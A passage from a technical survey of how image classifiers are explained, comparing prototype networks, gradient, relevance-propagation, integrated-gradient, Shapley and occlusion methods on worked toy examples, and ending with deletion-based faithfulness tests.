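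Their method also leaves out the background on purpose. Both versions of each photograph have the same surroundings, so the method excludes connections that carry information about the surroundings, because they show no difference between the two. If applied to the boat classifier that relied on water, it would search for a mechanism that recognises the boat and miss the water. A heatmap of one boat photograph is better suited to finding the classifier's reliance on water.

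### Classifiers that people can follow

Rudin objects more broadly to any attempt to explain a black box after training. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes. If an explanation matched the classifier perfectly, it would be the classifier, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. She argues that people making decisions about parole or medical treatment should use models whose own calculations they can understand.

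This argument is convincing for the explanations she mainly has in mind, simpler models that imitate a black box across all its inputs. It is less convincing for explanations of a single prediction, which can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "the left half decided it" is true of the ship classifier at (1, 0), although it leaves out much of what the classifier does.

Rudin argues that heatmaps are too incomplete. They show which part of an image a network uses, but not what it does with that part. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the two look almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it persuasive, which is why Rudin objects to papers that show maps for the correct label alone. Not every attribution method gives such similar maps for different classes, but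 the three portraits with highlighted eyes leave out the same information.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, which is the usual defence of black boxes, and for tables of meaningful features she has good evidence. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results and improving the data led to significant gains.

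Rudin also argues from theory that if many different models fit the same data almost equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one is simple enough to understand. This is a good reason to look for such a model, but it does not guarantee that one exists. A simple model also takes expertise to build and can mislead, for instance when it gives a large weight to a feature that only cancels noise in another. She nevertheless suggests a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

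Images are the hardest case for her. She admits that deep learning has brought major gains there and that interpretability has no clear definition. She responds by starting from how experts explain their judgements about images to each other: they point to parts of a picture and say what those parts resemble.

### This looks like that

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced ProtoPNet, a network built on this idea. It learns ten prototypical parts for each class, such as the head or wing of one bird species, and classifies a new picture in four steps.

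1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with a list of numbers describing each cell.
2. The network measures the squared distance d² between every cell and every prototypical part, and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is large when d² is close to zero and falls towards zero as d² grows.
3. For each part it keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the grid.
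4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototypical part with the closest matching patch from a training image of its class, so every part can be shown as a real picture. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network computed a similarity of 6.499 between the head and a stored woodpecker head, and 4.392 between the wing and a stored wing, and it used these numbers directly in the score.

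This gives something like the table for the four-pixel image, with a row for each prototypical part instead of each pixel. It also addresses Rudin's complaint about the husky. An explanation for "transverse flute" would have to show which parts of flutes the dog supposedly resembled, and a reader could see at once that the comparison was absurd.

The table is simpler partly because Chen and colleagues make their network rely less on parts of one species as evidence against another, by pushing the weights for such evidence towards zero during training. This makes explanations easier to read, but Hesse and colleagues found, with similar dog breeds, that ordinary networks do use features of one class as evidence against another.

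ProtoPNet's features come with a picture and a location, which is an improvement over the entries of a Fisher vector. But a deep network still computes the similarities, and the explanation does not show how.

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on such models and found this to be a serious weakness. A match between two patches does not show whether colour, shape or texture made them similar, so Rudin's objection to heatmaps also applies to these matches. People may also see no resemblance between the patches. In one example, a related model gave similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to patches that may look quite different to a person. Elhadri and colleagues also report that these models are not yet widely used.

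The location can be unreliable too. Each cell of the grid draws on a wider area of the image than the patch shown to the user, so changes elsewhere can alter the match. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) report a benchmark that modifies the image and checks whether matches and predictions change. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, while the accuracy of their own network, which compares patches with a fixed set of learned patterns, fell from 87.9% to 86.2%.

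### How accurate these networks are now

In 2018, switching from an ordinary network to ProtoPNet lowered accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species by at most 3.5 percentage points, and raised it with two of the six underlying networks. Newer designs have mostly closed the gap. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives each class five fixed slots and makes the slots compete for every location in the image. Its network matched or beat its ordinary counterpart in 39 of 45 comparisons and was never more than one point behind.

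That sounds like a clear victory for Rudin, but it depends on the counterpart. Carretero and colleagues and Janusz and colleagues both report results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, on four of the same datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary network in Carretero and colleagues | OPAL | Ordinary network in Janusz and colleagues | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
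| Cars | 87.8% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Dogs | 85.3% | 86.9% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Flowers | 95.6% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 97.0% |

On all four datasets, OPAL is more accurate than the ordinary network it was compared with but would score below the stronger version in Janusz and colleagues. ProtoQuant comes within a point of that stronger version on every dataset and slightly exceeds it on cars. These results suggest that prototype networks now lose little accuracy on these benchmarks, but not that they are better. The new design in *Diverse by Design* (2026) does less well, with a reported 81.57% on the birds, though it uses an older underlying network.

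Datasets of birds and cars suit this approach because their classes share the same parts and differ in the details. ImageNet is a harder test, and earlier prototype networks struggled with it. With ConvNeXt-Large, ProtoQuant reaches 82.87% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.14% for the ordinary network. With a vision transformer, it reaches 80.13%, compared with 80.70%. Neither group tested a model as large as DINOv3, so it is unknown whether the gap stays this small for the strongest classifiers.

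### Saying both what and where

A viewer shown a prototypical part must still work out what it is an example of. Concept-based explanations are meant to describe the evidence in terms people already use. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human concepts, such as "red crown" or "striped wing", and then computes the label from those predictions alone. Concept activation vectors similarly relate a network's internal activity to categories people have defined.

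Both can separate colour from shape, which a heatmap cannot do. But they can only explain a decision in terms of concepts that someone thought to include. If "water" is not among the concepts for boats, the explanation will leave it out, whereas a heatmap can still highlight the water. A named concept on its own also does not show where in the picture the network detected it.

ProtoQuant learns its vocabulary of concepts from the data and keeps their locations in each image. For each concept m, it maps how strongly the concept is present at each place in the image and takes the highest value as a presence score, sₘ. The score for class k is the sum of Wₖₘ × sₘ over all concepts, where no weight Wₖₘ is negative. With a classifier built this way, nobody has to choose between explaining the model and explaining a prediction, because the same formula provides both. The weights are the same for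 every image and describe the model, while the presence scores and maps explain the prediction for one image.

The learned concepts have no names, though, and they are not very consistent. Janusz and colleagues measured how often the patches that represent a concept show the same part of a bird, and the average was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanations can also be long. The network identified 87.76% of the birds correctly with its full vocabulary, but only 67.21% when it was limited to ten concepts per class to keep the explanations readable. Further training raised accuracy under that limit to 86.07%.

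## What it means for a region to drive a prediction

ProtoQuant computes its score as a sum over concepts, so a reader can see how much each concept added. Ordinary networks don't compute their scores this way, so finding which regions drove a prediction first requires deciding what "drove" means. Researchers use the word in at least three ways. A region may drive a prediction because a small change to it would change the score (sensitivity), because it accounts for a share of the score (decomposition), or because hiding it would lower the score (removal).

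In a linear classifier, a pixel's sensitivity is its weight, its share of the score is its weight times its value, and setting the pixel to zero changes the score by exactly that share. In a non-linear classifier, these three measures can conflict completely, even with only two inputs.

### A score with a ceiling

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ measure the evidence for a ship in the left and right halves of an image, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the score is

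f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The score rises with the total evidence until it reaches 1, and then stays there. It is 0 for an empty picture, at (0, 0), and 1 when there is a ship in one half, at (1, 0) or (0, 1), or in both, at (1, 1). The maximum of the two inputs has the same values at these four points, but it has a crease at (1, 1), where its slope is undefined, while the score is flat there.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network of this kind to show what goes wrong when a score saturates, meaning that more evidence no longer raises it. One way to build the function is

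f = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where relu is a common non-linear function in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. At (1, 1) this gives 2 − 1 = 1. Which half of the picture drove that result depends on the meaning and, for some meanings, on details that seem too small to matter.

### Sensitivity

Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient, the list of a score's slopes, as an explanation and kept the sign of each slope. In 2017 Montavon and colleagues described the common form of sensitivity analysis, which squares the slopes:

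Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Sensitivity analysis gives each input i a relevance score Rᵢ, which is the squared partial derivative of the classifier's score with respect to that input. The relevance scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the classifier's score is at this image, not how high it is. For a network that detects cars, the analysis therefore shows what makes the image more or less a car, but doesn't explain the more basic matter of what makes it a car.

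In the four-pixel image, the slopes for "cat" are the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, so the squared slopes are 0.04, 0.25, 0.01 and 4. The heatmap would be brightest at the bottom right, where an almost black pixel added 4 points to the score. It would barely show the top right pixel, which lowered the score by 115.5. The heatmap is correct about which pixel to brighten to raise the cat score fastest, but badly wrong about how much each pixel contributed to the score.

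At (1, 1) in the ship example, the evidence adds up to 2, but the score is capped at 1. Making the ship on either side slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so both slopes are 0 and the heatmap is blank, even though the score is at its maximum.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treated this as disqualifying. They required that if an image differs from a reference image in only one feature, and the two get different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Gradients violate this rule for the function 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but is flat at 2, so the gradient there gives x a score of zero. They named the rule "sensitivity", which is confusing because sensitivity analysis violates it.

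Bach and colleagues objected to gradients for a different reason. They wanted to explain why an image scores above zero, so they compared it with images that score exactly zero, where the classifier is most uncertain. The gradient points towards a nearby peak of the score, not necessarily towards the closest of those images. The features that would move the image to that peak may have little to do with what separates it from the other class.

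### Decomposition

A decomposition divides the classifier's score, f(x), among the pixels, so that their relevance scores add up to f(x), at least approximately. Bach and colleagues considered two ways to do this.

One is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by using its value and slopes at that point. They chose a root, a point x₀ where f is zero, so the value drops out and only the slopes remain:

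f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

Each term in the sum is one pixel's relevance, which is the slope at the root times the difference between the pixel's values in the image and in the root. In their 2015 paper on deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of a building, for which a good root is the same photograph with the building blurred. The trees and sky are identical in both versions, so they get no relevance, however strongly the classifier responds to them. The choice of root therefore determines which pixels can be relevant.

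In the ship example the only root is the empty picture, (0, 0), because the inputs cannot be negative. Both slopes are 1 there and both inputs differ from the root by 1, so each half gets a relevance of 1. The total is 2, twice the actual score, because the expansion applies the slopes at the empty picture all the way to (1, 1), but the score stops rising halfway. The method leaves out the terms involving several pixels, which would normally correct such errors.

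Roots are also hard to find for real photographs. Bach and colleagues warned that a search close to the original image can end at a picture that the classifier scores as zero but people cannot tell from the original. The difference between the two pictures then doesn't explain the classifier's decision. Following a straight line to the nearest image of another class is also a problem, because the line usually passes through pictures that don't look like real photographs.

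### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the other approach, needs no second image. It uses the fact that a network computes its score in layers, and divides the score up in the reverse order:

1. Run the network on the image and store the output aᵢ of every unit. Give the final unit a relevance equal to the score, f(x).
2. Divide the relevance Rₖ of each unit k among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. The message from k to i is Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ, where wᵢₖ is the weight on the connection from i to k, and the sum covers all the units that feed into k.
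3. Add up all the messages that arrive at a unit to get its own relevance: Rᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

The messages from a unit add up to its relevance, so the relevance in each layer totals f(x). Bach and colleagues called this a conservation law, and Montavon and colleagues later compared it to electric current, which is neither lost nor gained where wires meet. A unit that counted against the overall result gets relevance of the opposite sign.

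The ship network has two hidden ReLU units. For the input (1, 1), the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, which is subtracted from the score. The final score of 1 therefore splits into a relevance of 2 for the first unit and −1 for the second. The first unit received equal contributions from x₁ and x₂, so it passes a relevance of 1 to each.

The second unit is harder because it received three contributions: 1 from each input and −1 from its bias, the constant in x₁ + x₂ − 1. The result depends on whether the sum in the denominator includes the bias.

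| Treatment of the bias | Denominator | Passed to each input | Final relevance of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1 + 1 = 2 | −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Takes its share | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

If the bias is left out, the score is split equally between the two halves. Including it assigns the entire score of 1 to the bias and nothing to either half. A heatmap can't show the bias's score because the bias has no location in the image.

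Both versions have support in the literature. The general message formula of Bach and colleagues omits the bias, but their formula for neural networks includes it. They add that one can return the bias's relevance to the inputs if necessary, which would again give 0.5 each. The sample code that Montavon and colleagues published in 2017 sets the bias to zero. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) includes the bias and assigns it its share of the relevance.

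Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original rule, without adjustments for numerical stability, is equivalent to multiplying each input by its slope, up to a scaling factor. The slopes at (1, 1) are 0, so the result for each input is 0. Montavon and colleagues showed that these products do add up to the score in relu networks without biases. Doubling every input to such a network doubles the score, so the score can't level off as the ship score does.

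When contributions nearly cancel, the rule's denominator is close to zero and the relevance can become very large, so Bach and colleagues added a small stabiliser, ε, which absorbs some relevance. Another variant, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately, scaling them by α and β with α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, relevance follows only positive contributions. At (1, 1), these settings give 0.5 to each half however one treats the bias, because the second unit drops out.

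The 2015 work on deep Taylor decomposition gave the α = 1 rule a theoretical basis by making a separate small Taylor expansion at every unit instead of one large expansion for the whole network. The derivation requires zero or negative biases and treats some approximately constant quantities as constant. Montavon and colleagues recommended this rule as the default and suggested switching to α = 2 and β = 1 if the heatmaps look too diffuse. This advice is practical, but it means a heatmap's appearance can influence which rule is used to produce it.

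### Why adding up to the score is not enough

Bach and colleagues acknowledged from the start that conservation neither determines a unique answer nor guarantees a meaningful one. Their counterexample is a linear classifier, where the correct answer seems obvious. One rule gives each input its actual contribution plus an equal share of the bias. Another divides the score in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. The table shows both rules applied to the "cat" score of the four-pixel image.

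| Pixel | Contribution plus part of the bias | Score divided by size of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 11.475 | −8.145 |
| Top right | −115.225 | −84.000 |
| Bottom left | 2.675 | −1.745 |
| Bottom right | 4.275 | −2.909 |
| Total | −96.8 | −96.8 |

Both columns add up to the score (the second within rounding). In the second column, every pixel has the same sign as the score, so all four seem to count against "cat", although three of them raised its score. Bach and colleagues called this unrealistic for many classification problems, but the conservation law allows it, along with the heatmap that assigns the whole score to the first pixel.

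"On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation" defines relevance propagation as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy with different results. According to the paper, adding a constraint that a larger contribution must never receive a smaller share of the relevance would still leave the exact values open.

The choice of rule for distributing relevance can greatly change which region gets it. For max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the largest value, while Montavon and colleagues later recommended dividing it in proportion to the values. Suppose the evidence for a ship is 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, and the pooling unit has a relevance of 1. The earlier rule gives all of it to the left half, while the later rule gives 0.53 to the left and 0.47 to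 the right. If the evidence on the right rises to 1.1, the earlier rule moves all the relevance to the right, while the later rule changes the shares only slightly.

Wiring the same function differently can also change the result. Shrikumar and colleagues' version of the ship function is 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂), which gives the same output for every picture. At (1, 1) the relu contributes 0 to the score, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance. Leaving the constant out makes the rule divide zero by zero, which the stabiliser turns into zero. Either way the two halves get nothing, whereas the other wiring could give them 0.5 each.

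Sundararajan and colleagues considered it a basic flaw for a method to give different explanations for two networks whose outputs are identical for all inputs. They required the explanations to be identical too, a property they called implementation invariance. They argued that if training could have ended with either set of internal numbers, the explanation should not depend on which one it reached. This argument is right for a user who cares only about what the classifier does, but it is less compelling for an engineer who wants to repair a particular network, since the repair depends on that network's internal structure.

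### Integrated gradients

The alternative that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, integrated gradients, uses only the network's slopes, so wiring cannot affect it. It compares the image x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the slopes along the straight line between them:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In practice, a program brightens the picture from black to the original in 20 to 300 steps and computes the gradient at each step. It then averages the gradients and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the black baseline.

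For the ship function with baseline (0, 0), the path runs along the points (t, t). Both slopes are 1 until the total evidence reaches the ceiling at (0.5, 0.5), and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5 and each input differs from the baseline by 1, so each half gets 0.5. The average includes the part of the path where the evidence made a difference, which plain gradients miss.

The relevance scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property, called completeness, gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. It also makes the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a half-strength picture, (0.5, 0.5), its output is already 1, the same as the image's, so both halves get a relevance score of 0.

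Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no content of its own. They show why a low score alone is not enough with a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly, that scores zero for "elephant" but would leave its own traces in the heatmap if used as the baseline. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify. But the formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so black pixels always get zero when the baseline is black, even if they belong to the pupil of an eye.

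They supported the method with a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project among its participants. Any path from the baseline to the image yields a method of this type, and only such path methods always satisfy four conditions:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- An input that the function ignores gets zero.
- Scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sums of their scores.
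- The scores add up to the difference in output.

Integrated gradients uses a straight line, the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But Sundararajan and colleagues note that when averaging over several paths is allowed, at least one other method, the Shapley value, also meets all the conditions. The Shapley value is based on removing inputs.

### Removal

The simplest test of whether a region matters is to hide it and run the classifier again. This is called occlusion when a patch covers part of an image. The general name for removing a single feature is leave-one-out. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines the leave-one-out score as the output on the full input, f(x), minus the output with that feature removed. The score depends only on the classifier's outputs, so two classifiers that always give the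 same outputs get the same score, even if their internal structures differ.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods explain a prediction by removing features and observing how the output changes. They traced this idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies a cause by comparing two cases that differ in one circumstance. They showed that each of the 26 methods results from three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to observe, and how to turn the observed changes into one number per feature.

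The choice of replacement matters a great deal for images, because a classifier always needs a value for every pixel. Covering a sail with a black rectangle removes the sail but also adds a shape that may affect the prediction. Other methods blur the region, fill it with generated background or average over many possible fillings. Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the laws of probability is to average over fillings according to how likely they are given the rest of the picture. For photographs, this requires a good model of what images look like, and simpler replacements approximate this average.

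In the ship example, the result depends on the choice of summary. Hiding only the left half of (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), which still scores 1, and hiding only the right half doesn't change the score either. Occlusion therefore gives both halves 0, although hiding them together lowers the score from 1 to 0. Starting from an empty picture and revealing one half at a time gives each half 1, because either half alone raises the score from 0 to 1. The results differ because each half is sufficient for the score but neither is necessary.

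The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, combines these cases. A region's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the score when the regions are added to an empty picture one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Added by left half | Added by right half |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 1 | 0 |
| Right, then left | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value agrees with integrated gradients here, but the two can differ. Suppose a classifier needs both a hull and a sail, with the score min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ measures the hull and x₂ the sail. At (1, 3), with an empty picture as the baseline, the score is 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the hull, because the hull has the lower value along the whole path from the baseline and so limits the score. The Shapley value gives each part 0.5, because neither raises the score without the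 other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, conceded that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

Computation time is the main practical obstacle. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which have far too many possible orders to try them all. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, groups pixels into patches called superpixels and tries only a sample of combinations. In *Playing the Network Backward*, it used 80 superpixels and 2,208 samples and took 6.71 seconds per image on one graphics processor, while a form of relevance propagation took 0.10 seconds. Shrikumar and colleagues describe their method, DeepLIFT, as a fast approximation to Shapley values. It sends differences from a reference input back through the network in a single pass. For the ship function, it gives 0.5 to each half with either wiring, but it too can give different results for other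 equivalent networks.

### Where Grad-CAM fits

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks that combines sensitivity with decomposition. The method uses the last convolutional layer, whose units form feature maps, each showing where in the image one learned feature occurs. It averages the slopes of the class score over each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. This gives a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks they used, which is enlarged to cover the image. In networks that average each feature map and then apply a linear classifier, the weighted maps add up exactly to the score minus the bias, before negative values are set to zero. In other networks they need not add up to the score, and if the score has saturated, as at (1, 1), the slopes and the heatmap are zero. Selvaraju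 and colleagues found that their maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) criticizes the averaging because a feature that counts for a class in one corner and against it in another gets the same weight in both places. HiResCAM instead multiplies the slope by the feature value at each location.

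### Which meaning suits which purpose

The table lists the scores for the picture with two ships.

| Method | Left half | Right half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taylor expansion at (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Relevance propagation, bias left out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, bias takes its share | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hiding one half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
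| Revealing one half | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the Taylor expansion's scores are inconsistent with the method's own definition, because they should add up to f and do not. The other rows give correct values for different quantities, except for relevance propagation, where the choice between 0.5 and 0 is a matter of convention.

The Berlin researchers asked for the regions that led to a decision so that an expert could check it. A network that detects diseased retinas might behave like the ship function, so that either of two spots in an image is enough for the diagnosis. A doctor who wants to know where to look needs both spots marked, and the methods that give each spot 0.5 do that. Gradients and single occlusions would mark neither, leaving the doctor with nothing to check.

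Now suppose the doctor recognises one spot as dust on the lens. A relevance of 0.5 doesn't show whether the network would still report disease without that spot. A classifier with the score (x₁ + x₂)/2 also gives each spot a relevance of 0.5 at (1, 1), but hiding one spot lowers its score to 0.5, while the saturating classifier's score stays at 1. The doctor therefore needs to hide the spot, preferably by filling it in with healthy-looking tissue, and check the new score. If both spots are dust, the doctor has to hide them together, because hiding each separately would be misleading.

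Suppose an auditor suspects that a network uses water as a shortcut for recognising boats. If the network can recognise a boat from either the hull or the water, hiding the water in ordinary boat photographs may not change the prediction. Showing the network water without a boat would reveal the problem, because it tests whether the water is sufficient for the prediction. An auditor worried that the network will miss boats on dry land needs to know whether the water is necessary.

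Decomposition is the natural choice when people need to add scores up. *Analyzing Classifiers* compared the use of context for boats and sheep by measuring the relevance inside and outside a box, which only makes sense if relevance behaves like an amount. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums, where the number itself matters and a customer might want to see it broken down.

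Sensitivity is useful to someone who plans to change the input slightly, for example to test whether faint noise could alter the label. Of the candidate meanings of "drive", it fits the Berlin group's argument least well. That argument began with gradients in 2009, but by 2015 the group had rejected gradients evaluated at the image itself as a way to explain a score.

A decomposition is a reasonable first step in checking a decision because it takes little computation and marks regions that jointly contribute to the prediction. But only hiding a region can support a claim about its removal, such as "the network would not have predicted a ship without this region." People often read such claims into heatmaps, though theorems now limit what anyone can conclude from the scores alone.

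### Adapting the methods to transformers

Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion apply to a vision transformer with little change, because they treat it as a function. Relevance propagation needs new rules because its message formula assumes that units combine their inputs with fixed weights, while self-attention computes weights from the image. For each patch, the network produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to measure how much each patch should count for each other patch. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1, and these weights then multiply the values, so the image affects both factors in each multiplication.

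A heatmap of attention weights fails as an explanation because different weights can lead to almost identical predictions, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. Attention rollout accounts for depth by multiplying the weights through all the layers, with an allowance for the connections that bypass attention. It still leaves out the values, which carry the content that attention passes on, as You and colleagues point out.

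Two families of propagation rules are in use. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so the old formula applies and all the relevance goes to the values. A patch gets relevance for the content it supplied but none for directing the network's attention to another patch. AttnLRP (2024) divides the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

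Splitting relevance equally between the inputs to each multiplication makes the scores depend on the network's wiring again. You et al. show this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which is 24. A network that multiplies x₁ by x₂ first gives relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies x₂ by x₃ first gives 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both networks, for a total of 72, because removing any one input takes the product to zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input 8.

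They then trained a small attention model without softmax on handwritten digits and computed the same function in two orders. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, whereas invariance would require 1. This confirms that the problem also occurs outside toy formulas, in a trained model. Standard transformers, however, use a softmax, which prevents such a direct comparison.

You et al. also compared both rules with leave-one-out in BERT, an older language model, using film reviews. On a dataset of short texts, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients was close to zero on both. They treat leave-one-out as the reference and conclude that passing relevance through the softmax introduces errors. However, in the ship example at (1, 1), leave-one-out gives 0 to both halves, so its results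 would differ from those of a method that correctly divided the score between them. Similarly, if a review contains several enthusiastic words, removing just one may change little. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing decomposition with removal. CP-LRP's advantage on short texts is still informative, because both rules were compared with the same reference.

Normalisation is another obstacle because transformers rescale the features of each patch using their own mean and spread, so every feature affects all the others. The usual solution is to treat the mean and spread as fixed for a given image, as CP-LRP does with attention. The heatmap then explains the network only with its attention and scaling held at their values for that image.

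Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found another way that relevance is lost. A transformer has no built-in representation of order, so it receives the position of each patch along with its content. Earlier rules ignored this positional input and lost the relevance that belonged to it, which violated conservation. Bakish and colleagues treat each input as a pair of position and content, and assign relevance to both. For images, this could matter when a classifier responds to where something is, such as sky at the top of the frame, though a heatmap that combines the two scores will not show whether position or content was responsible.

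The adapted rules are convenient to run. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a study of forecasting models, computes relevance in a single backward pass by multiplying the input by a gradient, with small changes to how the gradient passes through attention and normalisation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules during text generation in language models that accept images. *LIG* (2026) adapts integrated gradients to transformers by applying it layer by layer.

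There is still no unique answer to which regions drive a prediction. *Playing the Network Backward* describes gradients and the αβ-rule as two versions of a game in which players choose a route backwards through the network, and the heatmap records where the routes end. One setting controls whether relevance mostly follows the largest contribution at each unit or spreads over many. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, raising this setting from 0.3 to 1 reduced a measure of how much relevance fell on the object from 0.723 to 0.461, although the network and its predictions stayed the same. At the higher setting, the heatmaps also marked surroundings that the network had used. The sharper maps from the lower setting did worse than older propagation rules in tests of what the output depends on.

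## Whether heatmaps show what the classifier relies on

When attribution methods produce different heatmaps, there is no known correct heatmap to compare them with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that anyone who already knew what mattered to a network would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap marks what the classifier's output depends on. Some tests measure how the classifier's score changes when the image is altered, while others alter the network and measure the effect on the heatmap.

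### Removing regions in order of relevance

In 2015 Bach and colleagues took black-and-white digits, switched the most relevant pixels to the opposite colour one after another, and recorded how the score changed. Later that year Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this pixel-flipping test to colour photographs:

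1. Divide the image into small squares and rank them by relevance.
2. Fill the most relevant square with random colours and run the network again.
3. Go on to the next square, leaving the earlier ones filled, and record the score each time.
4. Repeat the procedure in random order for comparison.

The first 100 squares were filled. Each measured 9 by 9 pixels, and together they covered 15.7% of the image. If the heatmap is faithful, filling squares in its order should lower the classifier's score faster than filling them in random order.

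| Regions removed | Score, most relevant first | Score, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each column can be summarised by the area under the straight lines joining its points, with the full range from zero to four regions counting as a width of 1. This area is the average height of the four steps. With the regions in order of relevance, the heights are 0.65, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, which gives an area of 0.35. In random order they are 0.85, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2, which gives 0.55. A smaller area means an earlier fall, so this heatmap ranks the regions better than chance.

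Samek and colleagues measured the average drop instead:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the sum runs from k = 0 to L, and the result is an average over many images. Larger values are better. In the example, the value is 0.52 for the heatmap's order and 0.36 for the random order.

The area under the falling curve became the common measure after *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) named it deletion and paired it with a second measure, insertion. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the most relevant pixels first. The score should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

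Both columns in the table start at 0.9 and end at 0.1, because every removal order starts with the whole image and ends with nothing left. The area depends only on how the relevance scores rank the regions, not on the sizes of the scores. If a method gives a ship's hull 60% of the score and the sail 40%, the test cannot show that the split should have been 90 to 10.

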